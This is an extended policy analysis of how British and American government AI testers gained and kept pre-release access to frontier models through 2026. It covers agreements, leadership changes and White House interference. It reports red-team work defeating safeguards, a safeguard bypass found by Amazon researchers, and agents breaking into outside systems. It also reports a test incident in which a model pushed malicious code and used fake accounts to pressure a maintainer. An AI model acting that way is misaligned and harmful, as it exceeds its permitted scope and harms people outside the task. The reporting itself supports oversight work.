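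The red team is a bigger problem for the idea. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that this team did the summer's work with both companies. Its leader in May 2026 was Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist who had joined after studying at Harvard and had passed up a technology job in San Francisco. He therefore had no old colleagues from a previous career at a developer to call on. He described a working relationship to The New York Times, in which his team shares the problems it finds and the companies try to fix them and report back. "They actually strengthen their system with us," he said.

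Davies's career shows that the person leading the attacks need not have worked for a developer, but it doesn't rule out that other people's contacts helped. When the 2025 testing began, the institute's chief technology officer was a former OpenAI manager and its chief scientist was an old colleague of Anthropic's chief executive. Either could have made the introductions for the team, which then proved its worth.

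The companies' accounts more directly support the idea that useful results led to deeper access. Anthropic described a relationship that began with consultations and grew into access at several stages of a model's development. OpenAI built custom versions of its system for the UK institute based on what the institute had already found. Those findings are the clearest documented cause of deeper access in this episode, because they came before the extra access.

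Irving said that developers cooperate because they had made public commitments and because the institute told them useful things. A civil servant would be unlikely to cite friendship as a reason, and no company would do so in a blog post, so their silence about personal ties proves little. But there is independent reason to believe that the information was useful, since the institute has, by Irving's account, broken through every set of safeguards it has tested.

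Anthropic opened the same kinds of material to the British and American bodies, although they employ different people, which suggests that no single friendship was responsible. Christiano's presence at the US center weakens this evidence somewhat, since he too had worked with Amodei at OpenAI. The speed of the ChatGPT Agent repair does not show whether personal ties mattered, because the flaw could have let an attacker take over customers' sessions, and OpenAI would presumably have hurried to fix it whoever reported it.

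Useful results cannot explain how the testing started, because a tester needs some access before it can produce any. If personal ties mattered, they probably mattered most in the autumn and winter of 2023, when the institute had done little work. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic could judge the institute on nearly two years of testing.

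## How written agreements turn personal trust into an institutional arrangement

By 2025 the developers had good reason to trust the British testers, but part of that trust was in individuals, who can change jobs. Suppose a developer's head of safety promises a former colleague in government early access to the next model. If either of them resigns, the promise may lapse without anyone deciding to break it. A written agreement is between the two organisations, so successors on both sides can continue the arrangement. Both governments have such agreements with leading developers, though outsiders know little about the terms.

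### What writing adds to a promise

When a written agreement names the company as the party, the commitment still holds after the executive who made it leaves. The company can still break the agreement, but someone there has to decide to do so.

A written agreement can specify which models the promise covers, how deep the access goes and how long a test may last, all of which Sunak's phrase "early or priority access" left unspecified.

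Confidentiality between friends depends on their character. A written agreement can state who may see the results, whether testers may publish them, and what testers must delete afterwards, and it applies equally to new testers. This should matter most for helpful-only models and lists of known weaknesses, which a cautious developer might otherwise show only to people it knows.

An agreement can also give each side a contact, preferably identified by position instead of by name, so that a tester with no friends at the company has someone to call. It can require the developer to give notice before ending the arrangement, so that it cannot simply stop answering messages.

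None of this requires a binding contract. Governments often use a memorandum of understanding, which usually records what the parties intend to do without creating duties a court would enforce. A binding contract wouldn't necessarily last longer, because it may let either party leave with a few weeks' notice.

### The American agreements

On 29 August 2024 the US center announced its first two agreements, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes as memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 May 2026 the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies these as the 2024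 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

| | Announcement of August 2024 | Announcement of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | "Major new models", before and after release | Models before release, with further assessment afterwards |
| Safeguards | Not disclosed | Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Testers | The US center | The US center, with evaluators from other parts of government |
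| Classified testing | Not disclosed | Allowed |
| British role | Center plans to give feedback in collaboration with the UK institute | Not mentioned |
| Name of the document | Memorandum of understanding | "Agreement" |

The 2024 memoranda set up a "framework" for receiving access, which is weaker than a commitment to hand over every model. NIST did not define a "major" model, so a developer that considered an update minor could perhaps release it untested without breaking the agreement. Neither announcement gives a minimum testing period or mentions a right for the center to publish its findings.

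The 2026 announcement gives better evidence that access had moved beyond personal trust. Developers accepted terms that let officials from other agencies join tests of models without safeguards, which they would be unlikely to accept if they reserved such models for people they knew. Some of those officials sit on the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that the center convenes, and many have presumably never worked with a developer's staff. The developer has to rely on the center to choose suitable people and supervise them.

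Classified testing is another difference from the British compromise of 2023, which limited testers to indirect questions about some dangers. American testers may be able to ask directly, but NIST did not disclose how often they do so or whether a developer must first put its model on government computers.

By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. That number is hard to interpret because it appears to include tests done after release.

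The center renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It could do this without the officials who had made them, because the agreements were with the agency. But a new administration can reopen the terms, so they last only as long as both sides want them. Since neither version is public, outsiders can't tell whether the new terms gave the testers more access or less.

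### What the American government keeps secret

NIST has described the agreements without reproducing them, so their legal form is uncertain. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, called the two memoranda "non-legally binding". That is probably right, since memoranda usually are, but the Commerce Department's announcement does not confirm it. The form of the 2026 agreements is even less certain, because "agreement" could describe either a memorandum or a contract.

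An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for another route to access, the voluntary framework mentioned at the start. A developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", which depends on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. A developer that offered only three days would still be within the terms. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes a requirement that this access be subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Another law firm's analysis, Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, notes that the order must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance.

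Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the government would share details of the framework only with the companies that attended a White House meeting on 4 August. The framework applied only to closed models, and no single department or official was in charge of dealing with developers. The national cyber director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce were leading the work together. A developer that doesn't know which office to call has good reason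 to try an official its staff already know, and a written arrangement should make that unnecessary.

On 9 September, 28 organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked President Trump in a letter to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signers accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but objected that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. People make much the same complaint about personal ties, that newcomers have to guess what insiders already know about how access works.

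### The British agreements

The UK institute's access agreements date from 2023, and outsiders know about them mainly from Matt Clifford's evidence to Parliament and TIME's reporting. The known terms, on logs, anonymity and classified material, mostly govern conduct during a test. Friends might give each other these assurances informally, and writing them down lets strangers rely on them too.

The agreements seem to have left harder questions open, at least at first. In February 2024 companies were still asking how long tests would last and what would happen after a bad result, perhaps because the agreements did not cover these points or because the two sides had not finished negotiating. The American announcements do not cover them.

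Clifford admitted that the companies could walk away "tomorrow", which suggests that leaving carries no serious penalty, whatever legal form the arrangement takes. Google DeepMind's 2025 research agreement with the institute doesn't change this.

Britain and the United States appear to have similar arrangements. In both countries, the developer agrees in writing to cooperate, the government keeps the text private, and the public learns about the terms from announcements and remarks by officials.

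### The White House Accord

In September 2026 the Trump administration obtained a more public promise. After OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, the president invited technology executives to lunch. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), better known as the White House Accord.

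The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. They also promised to give their oversight staff enough authority to stop models from breaking into other systems. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), independent auditors would assess whether the models work as designed, and an independent committee of each company's board would review progress.

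The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The deadline for the board committee is softer, since the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that each company "will aim" to have the committee meet by 31 January.

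None of these commitments gives a government body access to a model. The auditor is external but hired by the company, and the published commitments do not specify which models the auditor may examine or how closely. Stan points out that they also do not set a date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet seen a model.

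The signatories are also a different group from the companies that let the US center test their models. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it, but neither appears in the center's announcements of 2024 and 2026. The Accord cannot substitute for an access agreement, though it may improve safety inside the companies, and a good audit might give government testers useful information if the company chose to share it.

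Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism. This makes it rather like the Downing Street promise of 2023, which company leaders also made to a head of government in person. The administration has since made the Accord more institutional. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted a charter in October. The December meeting produced a calendar that other officials can follow, although a company that misses one of the dates breaks no law.

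### The private evaluators' contracts

The clearest public rules on what a tester may publish come from developers' arrangements with private evaluators, who have no government authority. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had already worked out some of the practice in the first half of 2026, when it reviewed a section of an Anthropic report on whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR also drew on evidence from a previous review, for which it had seen five passages withheld from the public and a draft internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark every conclusion that depended on unpublished evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) published the original and updated reviews, each with an appendix on how it had conducted the review.

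In February 2026 METR also began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought. METR's resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still cannot see the redacted text, but METR, which has seen it, tells them whether it would change the conclusions.

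In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The comparison with bank examiners leaves out an important difference, which is that METR's staff are inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have them there. A bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, so the bank cannot choose to end the examination.

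In November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded" assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a report to be delayed. A delay could do more damage than a redaction, because customers and officials cannot use a report to question the release if it appears after the model is on sale. But an assessor that can publish independently can presumably refuse a request for delay.

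On the public record, METR has a firmer right to publish what it finds at Anthropic than the US center has at any developer. The center's unpublished agreements may give it a similar right, and a government tester has its own reasons to withhold details about how to build a weapon. Still, the private contracts show that developers will accept written limits on their control over the release of unfavorable findings, and neither government has shown that it obtained such limits.

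### What an agreement cannot fix

Written agreements help access continue when staff change. When a tester resigns, the successor inherits the contact, the scope and the confidentiality rules, and doesn't have to win the developer's trust from scratch. A government that hires an outsider, or sends in a specialist from another agency, can point to terms the company has already accepted. If access did depend on a few friendships in 2023, such agreements could have made it much less dependent on them by 2026.

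Written agreements do less to ensure good cooperation, because they cannot require enthusiasm. A company can honour an agreement while giving testers a poorly supported connection and taking three days to answer a question. An old colleague, or a tester who has found useful flaws before, may still get a better version of the model or an extra week with it.

A voluntary agreement cannot stop a developer from leaving. Leaving would mainly hurt the developer's reputation, and only if other people noticed. Because the British and American governments keep the terms of their agreements private, outsiders usually cannot tell whether a refusal broke an agreement or was allowed by it. If a developer gave the US center four days with a new model, outsiders would not know whether it had agreed to four days or forty. Publishing even the minimum testing time and the definition of a covered model would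 make it harder for a developer to back out unnoticed.

Governments can also withdraw or reopen the terms. A third party can interfere with access that both sides want, as the White House did with British testing in 2026.

A developer may also have less freedom to refuse than its agreement suggests. 高 reported that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the White House's approach as a soft compliance system. In Ji's view, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. If so, the pressure comes from the government's other powers over the company, and the US center's testers benefit from it only while the White House wants them to have access.

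## What happened when staff and governments changed

If access depends on particular people, it should weaken when they leave. Since 2023, the US center has had a change of president, two changes of name and several heads, one of whom lasted only days. Over the same period, Britain has had three prime ministers and its institute three directors. Most of the leaders who left had never worked for a developer, so their departures mainly show whether access depended on whoever was in charge, and less about whether it depended on friendships at lower levels.

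### The US center after its first director

Elizabeth Kelly, the US center's first director, came from President Biden's economic policy staff and, as TIME reported, had worked on his AI executive order from the beginning. NIST announced her appointment in February 2024. The center reached its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August, while she was director, as Insurance Journal (2025) noted when she left.

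Kelly left on 5 February 2025, about two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office and rescinded Biden's order. The director of NIST had already left. Reports emerged later that month that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, starting with those still on probation, which included most of the center's staff because the center was new. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, judged the center "effectively done for".

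The AI Safety Institute continued under a new name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release from May that left the institute's duties largely unchanged. The administration then chose a different name from the one in the draft. That summer, the center was testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards.

Access therefore continued after Kelly left, and it probably deepened, because the 2024 memoranda had only set up a framework for it. This counts against the idea that the companies gave access as a favour to Kelly. Personal ties at a lower level could still have mattered, since a researcher with friends at OpenAI could have stayed through the change of president.

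CAISI also kept publishing reports, including a November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anyone could download that model, so the report is evidence that CAISI still had capable staff, but not that American developers were cooperating.

### Two accounts of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center, but he was out within days. His LinkedIn profile listed a technical job at Anthropic from December 2024. If former colleagues help a government get access, few people could have been better placed than Burns.

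The Washington Post reported that Burns had been director and that officials asked him to resign. Hansen, who summarised the story for MeriTalk, wrote that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, had published a milder version on 23 April. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that the Commerce Department had picked Burns, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

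The accounts differ on whether Burns took up the job, who decided against him, and why. Most later coverage is closer to the Post's account on whether he took up the job. Axios reported that he was pushed out after four days, and the Associated Press wrote in November that the center had hired a director and fired him within days. The Daily Signal's own article carries a note that an earlier version described Burns as leaving the center. The department also had a reason to prefer the milder version, because replacing a candidate looks more orderly than firing a director.

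The official's explanation doesn't rule out the Post's. Oddly, though, the White House needed to "realise" something that was on a public profile. Perhaps the Commerce Department knew about the Anthropic job and didn't mind, and the White House objected once it found out. This is a guess, but it would reconcile most of the two accounts.

### Why a past at Anthropic became a liability

Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration when Burns was chosen. It had told the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security", and the two sides went to court. Officials involved in the dispute may have thought that a recent Anthropic employee leading the government's testing body would side with the company.

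Mitchell cited a report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had shared with only about 40 organisations because of its hacking ability, so the administration had not turned against Anthropic's technology. Neither account mentioned any objection to Burns's time at OpenAI. The liability was therefore Burns's past at Anthropic specifically, at a time when the company was out of favour.

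This shouldn't reassure other recruits much, because nobody joining a developer today knows whether the company will be on good terms with the White House in two years. A researcher at Anthropic who is considering a government job now has to consider that they could lose it within a week. Burns would also have overseen tests of his recent employer's models, which was an ordinary ground for caution, but neither account gives that as the reason.

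Relations with Anthropic got worse in June, when its models went offline. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blamed personality clashes between the company and officials, and reported that personal dislike had also been part of the reason for the Pentagon fight. A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were unrelated but complained that Anthropic had communicated badly in both. The Commerce Department, which oversees the center, also put export controls on the company's new models because of their hacking ability, and lifted the controls about two weeks later.

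Other officials helped repair the relationship with Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was receptive and helped reopen communication with the company. Personal relations mattered in Washington in 2026, but the ones Axios describes were between a company and political officials, not between testers and their former colleagues.

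The center kept testing Anthropic's products through all this. *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a statement Anthropic made around the time of the export controls, which said the center's researchers had "tested both our prior and new safeguards" and found them extremely strong. Anthropic had good reason to publicize a favorable result while under export controls, so the praise should be discounted somewhat, but the company probably didn't invent the tests. The center could still examine Anthropic's safeguards about two months after the government had decided it didn't want a former Anthropic employee running the center.

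### More developers sign

The center's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI came on 5 May 2026, twelve days after the Daily Signal's story about Burns. The older partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), so the new agreements raised the number of developers with announced testing agreements from two to five. xAI was a notable addition because Elon Musk's AI businesses had stayed out of the center's early work on guidelines, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had joined.

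Fall had been in charge for less than two weeks, and negotiations with three large companies presumably began well before he started. So he and Burns probably both deserve little of the credit. The messy change of leadership did no visible damage to the talks, which is what one would expect if the companies were dealing with the agency rather than its director.

The companies also had a new reason to sign. A day before the announcement, reports appeared that the administration was considering requiring government clearance for new models before release. A developer that expects mandatory checks may volunteer in the hope of softening or avoiding them. The reports came too late to have started the talks, but the companies may have sensed earlier that the administration's attitude was changing.

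### Fall resigns and Raman takes over

Chris Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research. He was not known to have worked for an AI developer. He resigned on 20 July 2026, after about three months in the job.

Fall's departure also has two explanations, neither of which comes from him. A Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. But in April the department had introduced Fall as the next director and praised his scientific leadership, without indicating in its statement that he was filling in. Khanna (2026), a letter to the commerce secretary from Democratic congressman Ro Khanna, cites public reporting that the White House had abruptly ousted both Burns and Fall.

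Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had become director of NIST on 30 June and now also became acting head of the center. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. Sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the center still had none.

Access may have held, grown or shrunk after Fall left, and it is much harder to establish which than it is for the periods after Kelly and Burns left. None of the five developers is known to have withdrawn, but by then the White House had restricted what the center could publish, so the number of pre-release tests could have halved without outsiders noticing. Khanna also cited reports that the center had removed documentation about its testing agreements.

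### The halt in publication

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026 that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The pause was to last while the government implemented the executive order of 2 June. The Journal expected the center to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

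The order had given part of the work to other officials. In a letter of 26 June, the Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote that the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber defence agency would develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The head of the NSA would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd asked the administration to let the center continue its work and publish as much of it as possible.

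The rule on sharing results with developers could affect access more than the halt in public reports does. Useful findings helped deepen access in 2025, and a company that gets no findings back has less reason to share another model. But the rule applies to the new classified assessments, and the center may still be free to report ordinary flaws to developers, as it did with ChatGPT Agent.

At first, the center still published some reports despite the halt. On 8 July it released *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model. Later that month, it and the UK institute released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of another Chinese model. Both models were already available to the public. The halt may have been aimed at American models, which developers share in confidence, or officials may have been deciding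 case by case.

Even the reports on Chinese models had narrowed. Khanna complained that the latest ones no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration had told the center to study both in its own AI Action Plan. By November the Associated Press was reporting without qualification that the center had stopped publishing its research.

Developers do not appear to have asked for any of this. OpenAI had called for a stronger center the week before the Journal's story. The White House stopped the center from speaking publicly while the companies were apparently still letting it test their models.

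### Reporting to the White House

The center is formally part of the Commerce Department. In a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The story does not name the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

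Critics worry that political officials could alter or suppress a finding to please the technology industry. The Associated Press gave no example of this. Others told the AP that closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be true, and an informal arrangement makes such interference harder to detect because there may be no written instruction for Congress to request.

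Access could also improve or worsen. A developer may find it harder to turn down testers who report to the president's staff. But a company in a dispute with the White House, as Anthropic was for much of 2026, might hesitate to show its weaknesses to people who answer to its opponents. Even if the center kept all its agreements, it could be less able to tell the public something the White House didn't like.

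### What the center can do with its access

Access is of little use without people who know how to test models. The Associated Press reported departures from the center but not how many people left or what their roles were. The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over the same period, it went from no testing agreements to five, which suggests its resources were strained.

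Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the center could use more money. A bill then before the House would have raised the center's budget to $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thought the center needed closer to $100 million. Kratsios said that people who can test advanced models can easily earn more in the private sector, and he hoped to attract them for "tours of duty". A center staffed this way would constantly lose people, and many of its recruits would presumably come from developers and go back to them. They would bring fresh inside knowledge, but the center would have to rely on its written agreements to keep its access as staff changed.

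Some evidence suggests that the center was already getting less out of its access than the UK institute was. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the documents that developers publish alongside their models. The documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the US center. Anthropic's statement about its safeguards shows that the center was testing its products that summer, so a complete lack of access can't explain the difference. The center may have found less, had less time, or kept its findings secret.

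### Britain's changes of leadership

Rishi Sunak, who had obtained the first promise of access, lost the July 2024 election to Keir Starmer's Labour Party. If the companies had made the promise as a courtesy to Sunak, his defeat gave them a good opportunity to let it lapse.

Access grew after the change of government. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that Starmer's government had changed the institute's focus and, separately, signed a major deal with Anthropic on public services. The deal was not about testing, but it gave Anthropic another reason to stay on good terms with the British government. The institute did its most detailed testing with OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later.

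| Change | Date | Known access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starmer replaces Sunak as prime minister | July 2024 | Grew: by summer 2025, unreleased safeguards and models that don't refuse requests |
| Adam Beaumont replaces Oliver Ilott as director, on an interim basis | September 2025 | Held: Mythos and Fable 5 tested before their 2026 launch |
| Henry de Zoete replaces Beaumont | August 2026 | Interrupted in September, when the White House put it on hold |
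| Jade Leung steps down as chief technology officer | End of September 2026 | Too early to tell |

Anthropic's release schedule is a better explanation for the institute's few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than anything that happened at the institute. The short access looks like a decline because Anthropic released the model at the end of September 2025, just as the institute's directors were changing, but Apollo Research faced the same limit without a change of director.

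The AI Security Institute also kept publishing its findings. In summer 2026 it was publishing results on the hacking abilities of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, while the US center was under orders to hold back its reports. Transformer also credits the British institute with more influence inside government, including work with the National Cyber Security Centre.

These changes are a poor test of whether access depended on personal ties, however, because the people with the ties stayed. Leung and Irving, who had both worked at OpenAI, joined the institute before Sunak left office and were still there when Beaumont arrived. Leung gained influence under Starmer as the prime minister's AI adviser. The British record is therefore evidence that access could survive the departures of the prime minister who negotiated it and the institute's director, but not that it would have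 survived losing Leung and Irving in 2024.

In the autumn of 2026, Leung was no longer in her technical post, Irving was no longer listed among the leaders, and a third prime minister, Andy Burnham, was in office. These changes might have answered that question, but the White House had already interrupted the institute's access that September, so a decline in testing that autumn could not be attributed to Leung's and Irving's departures alone.

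## How the White House interrupted British access in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic released a leading model without first giving it to the UK institute, and it emerged that the White House was asking developers to withhold new models from British testers. Most of the testers and their contacts at the companies had not changed since the summer. But the US government had changed its mind about who should see American models first, and it had shown in June how quickly it could cut off foreigners' access.

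### The export controls of June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in collaboration with the US government. The UK institute had tested both before launch.

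Three days later the US government put export controls on the two models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect at once and required the company to keep the models from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The company says it suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, transcribed by Westminster Brief, one member said Anthropic got less than 90 minutes' warning.

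The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said weaker models could do the same, but trained a new classifier that blocked the method in over 99 percent of cases. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about extending Mythos 5 to more partners, including foreign ones.

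Anthropic also promised the US government that it would give chosen government partners expanded early access to models that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also assign technical staff to work with the testers. These promises did not bar Anthropic from showing a model to Britain, but it had just lost its two newest products for more than two weeks and still needed Washington's cooperation to supply Mythos 5 abroad. A company in that position will probably avoid annoying the White House, even where no law requires it to.

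In the Lords debate, the minister said that developers respected the institute and "that is why it has early access". The minister also said that Britain used the results to work with the National Cyber Security Centre on advice to companies and regulators about their defences. Without early access, Britain would therefore have less time to prepare and would lose a chance to find flaws in the model.

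Lord Tarassenko warned in the same debate that American models would be restricted again, and they were within three months. He advises the Alan Turing Institute, which wants public money to train a British model, so he had a reason to stress the danger.

### Requests before release

The White House soon began asking for restrictions in advance. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June, citing one person familiar with the matter, that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. One of them, the Office of the National Cyber Director, later made the request about British testers. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) reported that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use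 new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The voluntary August framework covered closed models, whose major developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). These three companies had promised Britain early access in 2023, and they now had to consider what the US government wanted before letting the institute test a new model.

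### Mythos 5.1 and Astra

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the UK institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that similar American organisations had received the model. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

As in June, Anthropic was releasing one model with two levels of safeguards. The public could use Fable 5.1, but only members of the company's trusted access programmes could use Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). British testers could therefore study Fable 5.1 once it was on sale, but its stronger safeguards made it a poor substitute for Mythos 5.1.

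ITPro asked Anthropic for a reason and had received no reply when it published. The closest Anthropic came to giving one was in its release announcement, quoted in Jones (2026), *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Anthropic wrote that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to add more partners, domestic and international, as quickly as possible. This statement is about who could use the model after launch, not who could test it beforehand. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to the British testers before its June launch, even though it was also restricting that model to a small group. But the statement does show that Anthropic was settling foreign access with Washington.

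OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Mythos 5.1. OpenAI classifies Astra's cybersecurity capability as "critical", so Washington had reason to care about this model too. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that the institute had tested Astra before its public release and was still working closely with Anthropic, but did not explain the institute's lack of pre-release access to Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic had a possible reason of its own for holding back. In July the institute discovered that models had taken actions against real people during its hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended test and affected people or organisations outside it. In the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer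 into accepting it. The institute (AISI, 2026) called this a serious incident, although it caused no real-world harm. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, which was their standard practice at the time.

The incident may have made Anthropic more cautious, but there is much better evidence for an American objection. A developer could reasonably want better containment before handing over a stronger model, but there is no sign that Anthropic asked for it. OpenAI let the institute test Astra about a month after the institute published its incident report, and Anthropic's own agents had also escaped from tests.

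British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, ITPro reported. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described a fear in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. At that point, the interruption was still publicly attributed to a choice by Anthropic.

### The request becomes public

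On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Politico also reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, since it had withheld Mythos 5.1.

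A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said the US went first "because they're American companies" and had done so with every new frontier model.

The security argument for limiting early access has some force, because a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before those flaws are repaired. The argument is weaker when applied to the UK institute, whose job is to find and report flaws, and which had published a joint study with the US center as recently as July. In the quoted explanation, the official talked about the nationality of the companies and made no complaint about the British testers.

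The official's claim about every new model is hard to reconcile with Britain's access to Astra, unless OpenAI let American testers finish before it gave British testers access. In that case, the White House was demanding that Americans test first, and Britain missed Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic launched the model before Britain's turn. But the policy may also have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

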